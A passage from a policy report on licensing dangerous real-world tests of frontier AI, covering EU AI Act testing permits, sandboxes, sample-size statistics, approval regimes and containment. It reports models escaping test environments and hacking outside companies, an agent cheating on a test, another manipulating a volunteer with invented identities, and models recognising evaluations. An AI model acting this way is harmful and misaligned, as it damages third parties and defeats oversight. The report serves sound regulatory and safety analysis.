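| Data transfers | Test data leave the EU only with the safeguards that EU law requires |
| Duration | The test lasts no longer than necessary and at most six months; the company can extend it by up to six more if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why |
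| Vulnerable people | Subjects who are vulnerable because of age or disability receive appropriate protection |
| Partners | Organisations that will use the system in the test receive the relevant information and instructions, and sign an agreement on who is responsible for what |
| Consent | Subjects give informed consent; police tests may go without it if asking would make the test impossible, but the test must not harm the subjects and the company must delete their data |
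| Oversight | Qualified people with enough training and authority oversee the test |
| Reversibility | People can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions |

The 30-day rule resembles the one for drug trials but lacks the exception for patients who cannot consent. Even for the most sensitive tests, Article 60 lets national law decide whether an authority's failure to reply counts as approval. A company might therefore need a signed decision in one member state but be able to start the same test in another if the authority does not reply.

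The time limit is also easy to extend, because the company only has to notify the authority and does not have to wait for an answer. If the authority misses the first deadline, a test could run for a full year without any official having decided to allow it. The authority can still demand information and carry out unannounced inspections, on site or remotely. Under Article 76, it can also suspend or end the test, or require changes, if a serious incident occurs or it has grounds to think that the company is breaking the conditions. But an authority that was too overworked to read the application is unlikely to do much of this.

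To obtain consent under Article 61, the company must explain the test's purpose and length, any inconvenience, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. It must document the consent and give the subject a copy. Subjects can leave at any time without giving a reason, and can have their personal data deleted immediately. Like the consent rules for drug trials, these rules protect only the people who take part, so a test licence for frontier models would have to protect outsiders mainly through containment.

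The reversibility condition is well suited to systems that make recommendations. A manager can ignore a ranking of job applicants, and a bank can reconsider a loan that software refused. Actions that a model takes on its own can be harder to reverse. For example, nobody can recall data that a model has stolen. A licensing law could adapt the condition by allowing only actions whose effects the developer can undo, such as changes to a simulated network that can be restored from a saved copy.

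If a serious incident occurs, the company must report it and immediately reduce the risk or, if it cannot, suspend or end the test. It must also have a procedure for promptly recalling the system, and must tell the authority about any suspension or early end and the final results. The company is liable for damage under ordinary EU and national law. Article 60 does not require insurance, unlike California's $5 million condition for testing automated cars, so an injured person might win a claim against a start-up that cannot pay it.

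### Which systems can use the permit

Article 60 originally covered only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III to the Act, including recruitment, education, credit scoring and policing. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended it to high-risk AI in products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and toys. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* shows the two versions side by side.

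The permit does not cover a general-purpose model on its own. Article 60 applies to AI systems with a high-risk purpose, and the Act treats a model as a component that can be built into a system. A developer could apply to test a recruitment assistant built on its new model, but not to test the model itself, for example to find out whether it tries to escape.

Article 60 provides a detailed permit for testing high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications. It would not cover the test in the invented case, even if the developer ran it on customers' real systems, because the models would be fixing software, which is not on the high-risk list. The Act has no rule on whether a company may run real-world tests of systems that are not high-risk outside a sandbox, so EU law has no equivalent permit for testing a model known to break into other companies' computers.

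The 2026 amendments also added Article 60a, which covers high-risk AI in products under Section B of Annex I, including cars, trains and aircraft. Member states may choose to allow real-world tests of these systems, but a state that does so must adopt a framework and notify the Commission before using it. The framework must include most of the Article 60 conditions. However, the company and the authority must agree on the testing plan, and Article 60a does not carry over tacit approval. Requiring agreement is a better rule for dangerous tests than allowing tacit approval. The article also omits the reversibility condition, presumably because a driving decision such as a wrong turn into traffic cannot be undone.

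The amendments would let the AI Office set up its own sandbox, the closest thing in EU law to a scheme for frontier developers. It could admit systems built on a general-purpose model by the company that made the model, or by another company in the same group, with exceptions for areas such as regulated products and the courts. A chatbot that runs on its maker's own model would probably qualify. The sandbox could also admit AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. However, the AI Office does not have to create this sandbox, and if it does, it must give smaller companies priority over the largest developers, whose tests are likely to be the most dangerous.

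### Delays and uneven standards

Member states originally had until August 2026 to open their sandboxes. Only one of the 27 had a working sandbox when EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the deadline by a year, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). A year earlier, *Global AI Sandboxes* (2025), from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reported that many member states had already set them up. The reports may differ because pilots and advice programmes can also be called sandboxes, even if they are not full sandboxes under the Act. Spain launched the first pilot in 2022 and restricted it to high-risk systems.

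The Commission must also adopt common rules on how the sandboxes select participants, monitor them and end projects. It took comments on a draft, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), until 13 January 2026, according to its *Regulatory Sandboxes* notice. The European Data Protection Supervisor was still commenting on a draft in March (EDPS (2026)). The Commission had not adopted the rules by 1 April, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026). The July amendments then required the rules to also cover how the sandboxes are governed, including the role of data-protection authorities. The Commission has to write separate rules on what a real-world testing plan must contain.

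According to the same paper, companies might choose the least strict sandbox if there are no common rules. National designs already differ, with some countries creating a central AI agency and others relying on existing regulators, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* describes. Uber's move to Arizona suggests that the worry is realistic.

On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed a recommendation on common principles for regulatory sandboxes in every field. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Member states agreed on the text in early December, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). Under the recommendation, they should set clear terms on who can take part and who is liable, plan how products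 will reach the market after testing, and have procedures for ending experiments that fail or could cause harm. The recommendation is not binding, so governments can still run lenient sandboxes.

### American and British schemes for AI

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan supports sandboxes throughout the United States, as IAPP notes, and several states have created or considered them. These schemes focus more than the EU's on relaxing rules that already apply to a product. The table compares two state laws, a federal bill and a British proposal.

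| Scheme | Duration | Rules it can relax | Reporting | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's regulatory mitigation agreements | 12 months, with one extension of up to 12 months | State rules named in the agreement, often through lower penalties or time to fix a breach | Consumer harm, privacy breaches and unauthorised use of data, plus whatever the agreement requires | In force since May 2024, with some agreements signed |
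| Texas's AI sandbox | 36 months, longer for good cause | State rules that would otherwise restrict the test, but not the core bans in the state's AI law | Quarterly, on performance, risks and feedback from users | In force since January 2026 |
| Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act | Two years, renewable four times, for a total of ten | Federal agencies' regulations | Harm to consumers within 72 hours, plus regular reports | A bill introduced in September 2025 |
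| The UK's AI Growth Lab | A limited period, with no general maximum in the proposal | Rules that block a particular use of AI, with some protections off limits | Terms set for each test, under close supervision | A government proposal of October 2025 |

Most of the practical experience comes from Utah. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy negotiates each agreement with the company and the agencies whose rules are involved. The applicant must show that it has the expertise and money to run the test, that the benefits to consumers may outweigh the risks of weaker enforcement, and that it has a plan for monitoring those risks. The agreement can limit how many users the company has and where it operates.

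In January 2026, Utah announced an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. State rules would normally require a licensed professional to approve renewals. The agreement covers about 190 common drugs and excludes riskier ones, such as opioid painkillers. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the system can renew prescriptions in that class without prior review.

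This is a sensible way to widen a permission as evidence accumulates, and an AI licensing authority could do the same with types of task. But even if the doctors found no serious errors in 250 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 83 (the upper limit at 95% confidence). That rate might be acceptable for errors a pharmacist would catch, but not for a fatal combination of drugs. The state also cannot waive federal law, so Doctronic remains subject to any federal rules on medical software.

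What Utah's office learned from its work on mental-health chatbots also contributed to a 2025 statute that requires such chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts what companies can do with users' data. Regulators may benefit more from a sandbox in this way than the participants do. But this doesn't show whether people using the tested products were safer, and the other three schemes provide even less evidence of that.

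Texas gives companies more time and more legal protection. During an approved test, the attorney general and state agencies may not punish a participant for breaking a rule that the programme has waived. The applicant must describe the system, assess its effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, and explain how it will deal with any harm. Some bans still apply, including the ban on developing AI with the intent to encourage violence, self-harm or crime. Three years is a long time for a product that may change every few weeks, and the state would rely mainly on quarterly reports to keep track of the changes.

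Under Cruz's bill, companies would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which would pass each request to the agencies whose regulations the company wanted to be exempt from. An agency that missed its deadline would be treated as having no objection, and the White House office could overrule an agency that refused. The bill would therefore give the final decision to an office with little experience of supervising products. The exemptions could also last ten years, which is hard to call a test when Zoox's demonstration permit lasted one.

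The UK's proposed Growth Lab is unusual in using a licence. A company would receive permission to test an AI product under modified rules, and breaking the terms or creating an unacceptable risk would end the test and could lead to a fine. The government asked whether it should run the lab itself or leave it to existing regulators. It also suggested that some protections, including consumer and workers' rights, should not be open to modification. Its examples came from fields such as health care and housebuilding, where old rules were written for work done by people. The government designed the scheme to stop those rules from blocking useful products, and a developer whose model had failed a safety test would need a different kind of permission.

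## Deciding an application: evidence, stages and who decides

An official who reviews a test application has to decide whether the test would answer a question worth the danger, and whether the developer can limit that danger. The official does not have to decide whether the model is safe, since the developer applies because the model fails a release requirement or because nobody knows whether it does. No government appears to have published a form for this review, so the one below is a suggested design, filled in for the invented case.

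| The application states | What the developer in the invented case might write |
|---|---|
| The exact version | Digital fingerprints of the old and repaired models' files, with the instructions and tools each will have |
| The rule and the shortfall | The limit is 1 seriously harmful unauthorised action in 10,000 tasks. The old model's rate is 1 in 500, or 20 times the limit. The repaired model's rate is unknown. |
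| The question | Does the repaired model stay under the limit on realistic software tasks? |
| Why a safer test would not answer it | The model breaks into other systems only when it has working tools, so text-only tests do not show the fault |
| The worst credible outcome | The old model gets out, breaks into a stranger's servers and copies data that nobody can recall |
| The people and systems exposed | The developer's network, the cloud company that hosts the test, any outside software service the model could reach, and the customers of each |

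Applicants will be tempted to rush through the safer alternatives. This developer could first replay the tasks on which the old model misbehaved, or apply the same repair to a smaller model. Neither would establish a rate of 1 in 10,000 on realistic work, but if the repaired model fails the replayed tasks, the dangerous test isn't needed yet. A reviewer could reasonably refuse an application that lacks those results. The reviewer should also ask what the developer will do after each possible outcome, because a test that wouldn't change what the developer does next is not worth any risk.

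The worst credible outcome is harder to define. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, recall that financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis missed the worst case because nobody had imagined a large enough fall in house prices. They also warn against adopting the strictest possible rule just because somebody can imagine a horrific result. One workable convention would be to assume that the strongest barrier fails and the model then does the most harm its measured abilities allow.

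The list of exposed systems should include the evaluator's own systems and those of unrelated companies. In a misconfigured test at the UK AI Security Institute, a model ran code on an outside internet service while trying to get into the institute's evaluation systems.

### How many clean tasks the developer needs

The limit in the invented case is a rate, so the developer has to count tasks and failures. Suppose the tasks are independent, so that the result of one gives no information about another, and the model's true failure rate is p. The chance of n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when n is about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This gives the "rule of three", which puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n tasks without a failure.

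To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the developer therefore needs 29,956 clean tasks, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026). The largest of the eight widely used test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, so a clean run on it would only show that the rate is at most 1 in 701.

If the repair did nothing, the model would still fail at the old rate and make about 60 seriously harmful attempts in 30,000 tasks, so the reviewer should not authorise the whole run at once. A first stage of 1,500 tasks without a failure would rule out the old rate with 95% confidence. If the developer stops at the first failure, it would discover a useless repair after about 500 tasks on average, with one harmful attempt instead of 60. A partial repair is harder to detect, because a model that now fails 1 task in 5,000 would pass the first stage about three times in four, though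 it would almost certainly fail at least once in the full run.

The old model is included to show that the tasks still provoke the fault, a check that Kaur calls a positive control. About 5,000 tasks are enough for this, rather than 30,000, because they should produce ten or so harmful attempts. The containment then has to withstand 50 fewer attempts.

A rule that allows no failures will often reject models that meet the legal limit. A model that fails once in 20,000 tasks, half the limit, would pass the full test only 22% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a model would need a true failure rate of about one in 585,000 tasks. The developer could instead propose a longer test that allows a failure or two. In every row of this table, a model exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing.

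| Failures allowed | Tasks needed | Chance of passing for a model that fails 1 in 100,000 | True rate needed to pass 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 74% | 1 in 585,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 | 92% | 1 in 133,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 97% | 1 in 77,000 |

Before the test starts, the licence has to specify which row of the table applies. Otherwise, a developer that planned for no failures but saw one could ask for another 17,400 tasks and use the second row. That would raise the chance of passing for a model exactly at the limit from 5% to almost 8%. Retesting after each repair is a bigger problem. If ten successive versions all have a failure rate exactly at the limit and each gets a fresh test, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes by luck. The application should therefore list every earlier attempt at the same test.

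A 95% limit is also weaker evidence than it sounds. A model that fails once in 20,000 tasks is only about 4.5 times as likely to complete 30,000 tasks without a failure as one that fails once in 10,000. Kaur suggests basing the standard on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the regulator initially considers the two failure rates equally likely, the developer would need about 92,000 tasks without a failure to distinguish between them. This standard is for release, but it also matters for the test licence, because a test too small to satisfy the people who decide on release exposes outsiders to danger without producing a usable result.

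### Tasks that resemble each other

These figures assume that the tasks are independent, which they seldom are in real test sets. Test designers usually write a limited number of templates and vary the details, so a model that handles one version well will probably handle the others well. The usual correction is to divide the number of tasks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. In Kaur's example, families of 25 tasks with a correlation of 0.1 give a divisor of 3.4.

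On that assumption, 30,000 tasks would count as only about 8,800 independent ones, and a run with no failures would put the upper limit near 1 in 2,900. Kaur cautions that this substitution is only a rough guide. To close the gap, the developer would have to write new families rather than more variants, because with 1,200 families at that correlation, even an unlimited number of variants would count as no more than 12,000 independent tasks.

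The correlation can be much higher than 0.1. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a set of questions about maintaining industrial equipment, has families of about 45 questions generated from the same rule. The average correlation within each family was about 0.9, so the whole set provided only as much information as about 130 independent questions. Harmful actions may cluster less than these questions, which test knowledge, but a developer should have to show that they do.

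*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that pilot studies are usually too small to estimate such a correlation well, and that standard corrections understate the uncertainty when tasks come from only a few sources. Requiring many separate sources from the start, such as software projects from hundreds of unconnected customers, would be safer than relying on a small pilot.

Published results often lack the details needed for any of these corrections. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero rates developers had reported. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, while an Anthropic result counted tasks on which the model had 30 tries. Neither count can go directly into the rule of three. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one result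 that gave exact numbers of both failures and trials. An application form could easily fix this by asking for both numbers, along with the number of tries per task and the source of each task.

When a harm takes several steps, the evidence also depends on how much progress the model keeps after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses tests that start a model at each step of a dangerous task in turn. Suppose a break-in takes four steps and the model has a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding at each. Its chance of finishing within 100 attempts is about 1 in a million if every failure sends it back to the beginning, but about 1 in 54 if it keeps its progress.

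The same clean test record can therefore justify permitting very different numbers of attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a model that failed all ten tries at each of the four steps in a break-in. At 97.5% confidence, the chance of a complete break-in stays below 1 in 100 for 169 further attempts if each failure erases the model's progress, but for only 10 if the model keeps its progress. The calculation also assumes that the model is no better at each step in the real run than it was in tests from prepared starting points. An official should ask what a model can save between tasks before agreeing to the number of attempts.

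### When the model recognises the test

A larger sample does not help if the model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

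Li and colleagues measured whether models can spot a test when asked, but the evidence on whether models act on that recognition is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention being in a test. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

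Apollo Research reached a similar view of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The newsletter Transformer quotes Apollo as saying that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

Repairs can make this worse. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), OpenAI found that training against scheming reduced models' covert behaviour but also made them more aware of their situation. Some of the apparent improvement may have come from that awareness. The developer in the invented case could use the old model to show that the tasks provoke the fault, but a repaired model that is better at spotting tests could still pass them without being any safer in real use.

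An application should therefore report how often both versions recognise the planned tasks as tests. Counting how often a model mentions a test is not enough, because it may recognise one without mentioning it. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes an audit that narrows the safety claim to fit what the developer knows about recognition. For example, if the repaired model recognised 80% of 30,000 tasks and might have behaved well only for that reason, the other 6,000 clean tasks would support an upper limit of 1 in 2,000 on the rate of bad behaviour. If it recognised all of them, the clean record would provide almost no evidence about real use. A reviewer should then refuse the large test until the developer has more realistic tasks, because the full run would involve most of the danger but produce very little evidence.

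### Express approval, tacit approval and notice

Under express approval, a developer must wait for a signed decision before testing. Under tacit approval, it can start if the office has not refused by a deadline, and under notice, it can start once it has notified the office. The three work much the same when the office has enough reviewers. When it has too few, express approval delays tests, while tacit approval and notice can let them start unreviewed.

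An office that can review 20 applications a month but receives 30 will fall behind by ten a month if each one needs its approval. After a year, 120 applications will be waiting, and a new applicant can expect a six-month delay. Developers will then test less, describe risky tests as harmless, or move them abroad. The office's managers will also press reviewers to read faster.

If applications are approved automatically after 30 days, no queue forms, but ten tests a month start before anyone has read the application. Those may well be the most dangerous tests, since complicated tests take longest to review. A longer deadline helps with a temporary rush but not with a permanent shortage of reviewers. Congress extended the 60-day limit in American drug law to 180 days in 1962, according to Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes an approval scheme for frontier AI.

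A notice requirement has the same gap, and ten notices a month would go unread. But nobody would mistake an unread notice for an official judgement that the test is safe, and the office could still use the records in a later investigation. For tests with modest hazards, requiring notice is probably the best use of a small staff.

A short-staffed office may also be tempted to approve now and collect missing evidence later. In drug regulation, such evidence has often been slow to arrive. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of medicines that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies.

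If the authority does not answer a licence application by its deadline, the application should count as refused. The law could still protect applicants from delay without allowing tests that nobody has reviewed. An authority that missed its deadline could be required to refund the fee, report the delay to the legislature and hand the application to an outside panel with power to decide it.

### Does the case against drug-style approval apply to tests?

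Carpenter and Ezell use the term "approval regulation" for a system in which a firm must run tests and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step. They doubt that simply copying the FDA would suit frontier AI, although they say the obstacles could shrink as methods improve. Their objections concern product approval and do not all apply equally to a licence for tests alone.

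A drug regulator knows what product it is regulating, but an AI regulator may not, because other companies can retrain a model or build tools around it until it is unclear whether it is still the same product. This is less of a problem for a test licence, because one developer normally holds the model during the test and the licence can specify the version.

Harms are harder to predict for AI than for drugs. Drug reviewers have decades of evidence about which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can usually estimate how likely they are. Nobody has a complete list of what could go wrong with AI, let alone the probabilities. A test licence avoids part of this difficulty, because the official does not have to predict what millions of users will do with the model. However, the official still has to judge how a model might escape, and in July 2026 OpenAI's models found a way out that the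 company had not blocked.

The objection about enforcement is stronger against a test licence than against a release licence, because a release is public, while a company can run a forbidden test on its own servers without anyone outside noticing. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that companies that rent out computing power could detect large training runs. Running 30,000 tasks would use far less computing power and look much like ordinary work. Carpenter and Ezell also point out that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that nothing similar exists for AI developers. A test licence would need inspections and legal protection for employees who report unlicensed tests. Otherwise, careless developers would ignore it and the burden would fall only on careful ones.

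Approval regulation gives firms a reason to behave well, since a company that will need more approvals wants the regulator's trust. That should also apply to the few developers that would seek test licences repeatedly. But drug companies run more trials than they otherwise would because they need the results for approval, whereas requiring permission for the tests themselves makes each test more expensive. Without a firm release requirement, a developer might run fewer tests.

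Carpenter (2024) argued in an earlier draft of *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that governments can try parts of approval regulation without building an entire FDA. Licensing a small class of dangerous tests would be such a trial, and it would show whether officials can judge containment before anyone asks them to judge a finished product. The published paper adds the caution that an early catastrophe may leave no chance to use what was learned from experience.

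### A full approval scheme, and mandatory vetting

Salvador is more optimistic and proposes a system based on aircraft certification. Any developer planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would first need permission from a new federal agency. The application would describe the model, the training timetable, the abilities expected at each checkpoint (a saved intermediate version), the safety measures and the security of the data centres. A board of officials and independent experts would review the application, and could pause training if the model was far more capable than forecast. After training, the developer would run agreed experiments to show that the model was fit for release.

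A test licence could take two ideas from this scheme. The agency would repeat a sample of the developer's experiments without announcing its choices in advance, which would make it riskier to report false results. It could also certify a data centre once for several projects, so that reviewers would not have to examine it for every application. Forecasts of a model's abilities would be useful too, because a model that greatly exceeds its forecast may be too capable for the containment the official approved.

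Licensing only the tests would also leave a gap. Salvador would control training partly because somebody could steal a dangerous model before anyone had tested or released it. A test licence would not cover a model sitting untested on the developer's servers, so it would do little to prevent theft unless another law required good security. But the power to license training is far greater than the power to license tests, because wrongly refusing an application could stop an entire product rather than just delay an experiment.

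In *Check Before Launch*, published by the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that vetting before release should be compulsory. Companies can walk away from voluntary reviews, which Sexton does not think society would accept for cars or medicines. Sexton also argues that the government already decides which models reach the public, but without a proper process. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export-control order against Anthropic's Fable 5 after another company reported a way around the model's safeguards. The order effectively suspended access worldwide, and the government later lifted it without explaining what had changed.

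That argument is about release and does not by itself show that tests need licences, but compulsory vetting would make it harder to avoid asking whether they do. Sexton wants decisions to block a model to be time-limited and reversible, which is possible only if somebody is allowed to test the repairs. Delays in licensing tests would also do more damage than delays in approving releases, because a developer releases a major model a few times a year but might test repairs every week.

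### Capture and arbitrary decisions

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, draws a different conclusion from the Fable 5 order. It expects an office with power over releases to favour the companies it knows, punish those that politicians dislike and leave everyone unsure of the rules. It considers FDA-style approval a bad model for AI, but thinks the informal system of 2026 is in some respects worse than formal licensing, because the government published no standard and gave Anthropic nothing to appeal. Cato wants Congress to set the limits of any such power, and officials to publish reasons that companies and scientists can challenge.

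A test licence gives officials somewhat less power to abuse, because it does not determine what the public may use. But a developer that cannot test a repair cannot show that its model meets the release requirement, so an official could still keep a disfavoured company off the market by delaying its test applications and blaming the shortage of staff. Cato's demands for a written standard, published reasons and an appeal therefore apply almost as strongly to test licences.

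Publishing the reasons for a decision is harder when the licence is for a test, because the reasons could describe a working attack or a weakness in the containment. The authority could publish a summary that gives the type of test, the decision and the main reason for it, and keep the technical annex secret. Outsiders could then at least check whether the authority treats similar applications alike.

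### Who should decide, and with what resources

A government office could decide applications, or the law could leave the decision to licensed private firms like the verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act. Sexton sees advantages in both. Private verifiers might work faster and would be more independent of the White House, but the developers they check would pay them, and they would find it harder to get access to classified information. If a test could harm strangers, a public authority that courts and legislators can hold to account should make the final decision. Private specialists could inspect the containment and report what they find, provided the authority chooses and pays them.

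The authority would need people who can break into computer networks, people who understand how models are trained, and statisticians. They are hard to hire, and Salvador reports that only about 5% of people with doctorates in AI work in government. Sexton puts the budget of CAISI, the American government's AI evaluation centre, at $15 million and calls for at least $100 million a year. If each specialist costs $300,000 with overheads, $15 million would pay for about 50 people and $100 million for about 330, before any spending on computers. By comparison, the aircraft certification service of the US Federal Aviation Administration has more than 1,400 staff.

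An office that licensed only dangerous tests by a few developers might manage with several dozen specialists. Salvador expects the number of applicants to stay small because frontier models are expensive to train. But he also cites a forecast that the cost of reaching today's threshold abilities will fall from over $150 million to $1 million by 2028. If that forecast is even roughly right, the law should let the office change what needs a licence without waiting for new legislation.

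Fees could cover much of the cost. According to Salvador, they provided slightly more than half of the FDA's $4.6 billion budget for medical-product safety in 2024. But an office that earns its income from applications has a reason to keep applicants happy. A yearly charge on every registered frontier model, which could be lower for smaller firms, would be safer because the office's income would not depend on how many tests it approved.

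Regulatory capture is a serious risk, even without corruption, because there are so few developers. Reviewers would deal with the same handful of companies every month, and those companies would be their most likely future employers. Barring reviewers from working for an applicant for a year or two after they leave would help, but it would make recruitment even harder. Outside experts without financial ties to any developer could review a sample of both approvals and refusals. Appeals would not correct excessive leniency, because applicants do not appeal against permits they are granted.

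A developer whose application fails should receive written reasons and a second review within a few weeks by people who took no part in the first. After that, it should be able to go to court, where judges would probably defer to the authority on technical questions but could overturn a decision that ignored the evidence or treated similar companies differently. The test should not begin while the appeal is pending. The people exposed to the test would want to challenge an approval rather than a refusal, but they usually don't know the test is planned. For the largest tests, the authority could confidentially consult the companies whose systems the application lists, and give them the same right to a second review if the authority approves the test over their objections.

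## Keeping a dangerous model inside the test

An official who approves a dangerous test relies heavily on what the developer says about how the model will be contained. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each learned that they had been wrong about their own containment. Their models had entered outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, which measure how well a model can break into computers.

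| Developer | When it happened | Who was affected | What the developer believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2026 | Hugging Face, a customer of the cloud company Modal, and users of a few other online services | The test environment was isolated, and staff had checked it |
| Anthropic | January 2026, then three more incidents from April onwards | Three organisations in the later incidents, and other third parties in January | The models had no internet access |
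| Meta | Before 5 August 2026, when Meta confirmed it | One company, whose internal systems the model changed | The model had no internet access |
| Google | May 2026, confirmed on 18 September | Three companies | The model could not get online |

The causes differed. OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown software flaw, whereas configuration errors had left the internet open to the models from Meta and Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The European Commission is now examining the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

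### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI's models got furthest outside their test. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. An unreleased research model did most of this while trying to cheat on a test by finding the answers elsewhere, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

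OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated" when it first disclosed the incident on 21 July. The company later said it had "tested and validated" the environment. That may well be true, but its checks missed the flaws that the models found.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests before anyone at Hugging Face was harmed. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and noticed internet access that the rules did not allow. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

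By 4 July, the agents had put so much load on a shared internal service that it failed. Responders then discovered that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The models were back on the internet the next day, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The managers who handled the service failure had not understood the significance of the agents' messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also examined those messages.

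Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had been in its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe. OpenAI did not work out that its models were probably the intruder until 20 July, after another internal alert.

The June decision is the most useful for a licensing authority to study. When a model's task is to hack, staff can easily dismiss an alert about hacking as a normal part of the test. A licence should therefore list the events that require stopping the test, such as any contact with a computer outside it, so that the person on duty does not have to judge how serious an event is.

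### One testing company, four developers

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In the one with the most serious impact, a model got into a company's database holding several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and notified the three affected organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed the incidents.

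All three incidents took place in environments built by Irregular, an outside company that runs security tests for AI developers. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, but in September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real.

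Irregular told Reuters that Meta's incident was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue", according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026). A person familiar with the matter told Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, that the model had changed the hacked company's internal systems. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reported that Irregular had also confirmed that the same security issues were behind Google's incidents. Google's model stopped once it recognised that the companies were real. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had also attacked a real website in one of Irregular's tests, separately from the Hugging Face incident.

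A source told Axios that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side could have made assumptions about the other. A licence could name one organisation as responsible for the network and require both sides to sign the same description of it. An authority that licensed each developer separately, without inspecting the tester, might have approved the same faulty set-up four times.

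Nobody noticed the fault for months. Anthropic's first search missed the records of its January incident, so the incident became known only in August. If somebody had noticed it in January, Irregular could probably have prevented most of the later intrusions. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the company has taken corrective measures and plans a paper on how to run such tests securely.

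The UK AI Security Institute had a different kind of failure in July. It had deliberately given the models internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. The institute had accepted the risk of internet access for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. A test licence for a named model would have forced it to reconsider the risk.

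### Conditions for containment

The conditions below are a suggested design. Most resemble changes the developers made after the incidents, and nobody has yet shown how well the conditions work together. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it.

| Condition | Purpose | Cost to the test | What an inspector does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No route to outside networks, with at least two separate barriers | Prevents one fault from letting the model out | The model cannot look things up or download tools, so it may seem less capable | Reads the network settings, then disables one barrier in an empty environment to see whether the other holds |
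| Proof of separation before every start | Catches false beliefs about the environment | Hours or days of preparation | Tries to reach an outside computer from inside, and reads the results of the developer's own attempts |
| Passwords and keys that work only in the test, and a time limit on each run | Limits what the model can reach and how long it can keep trying | The test cannot measure very long tasks | Compares the keys in the environment with an approved list, and the run times with the limit |
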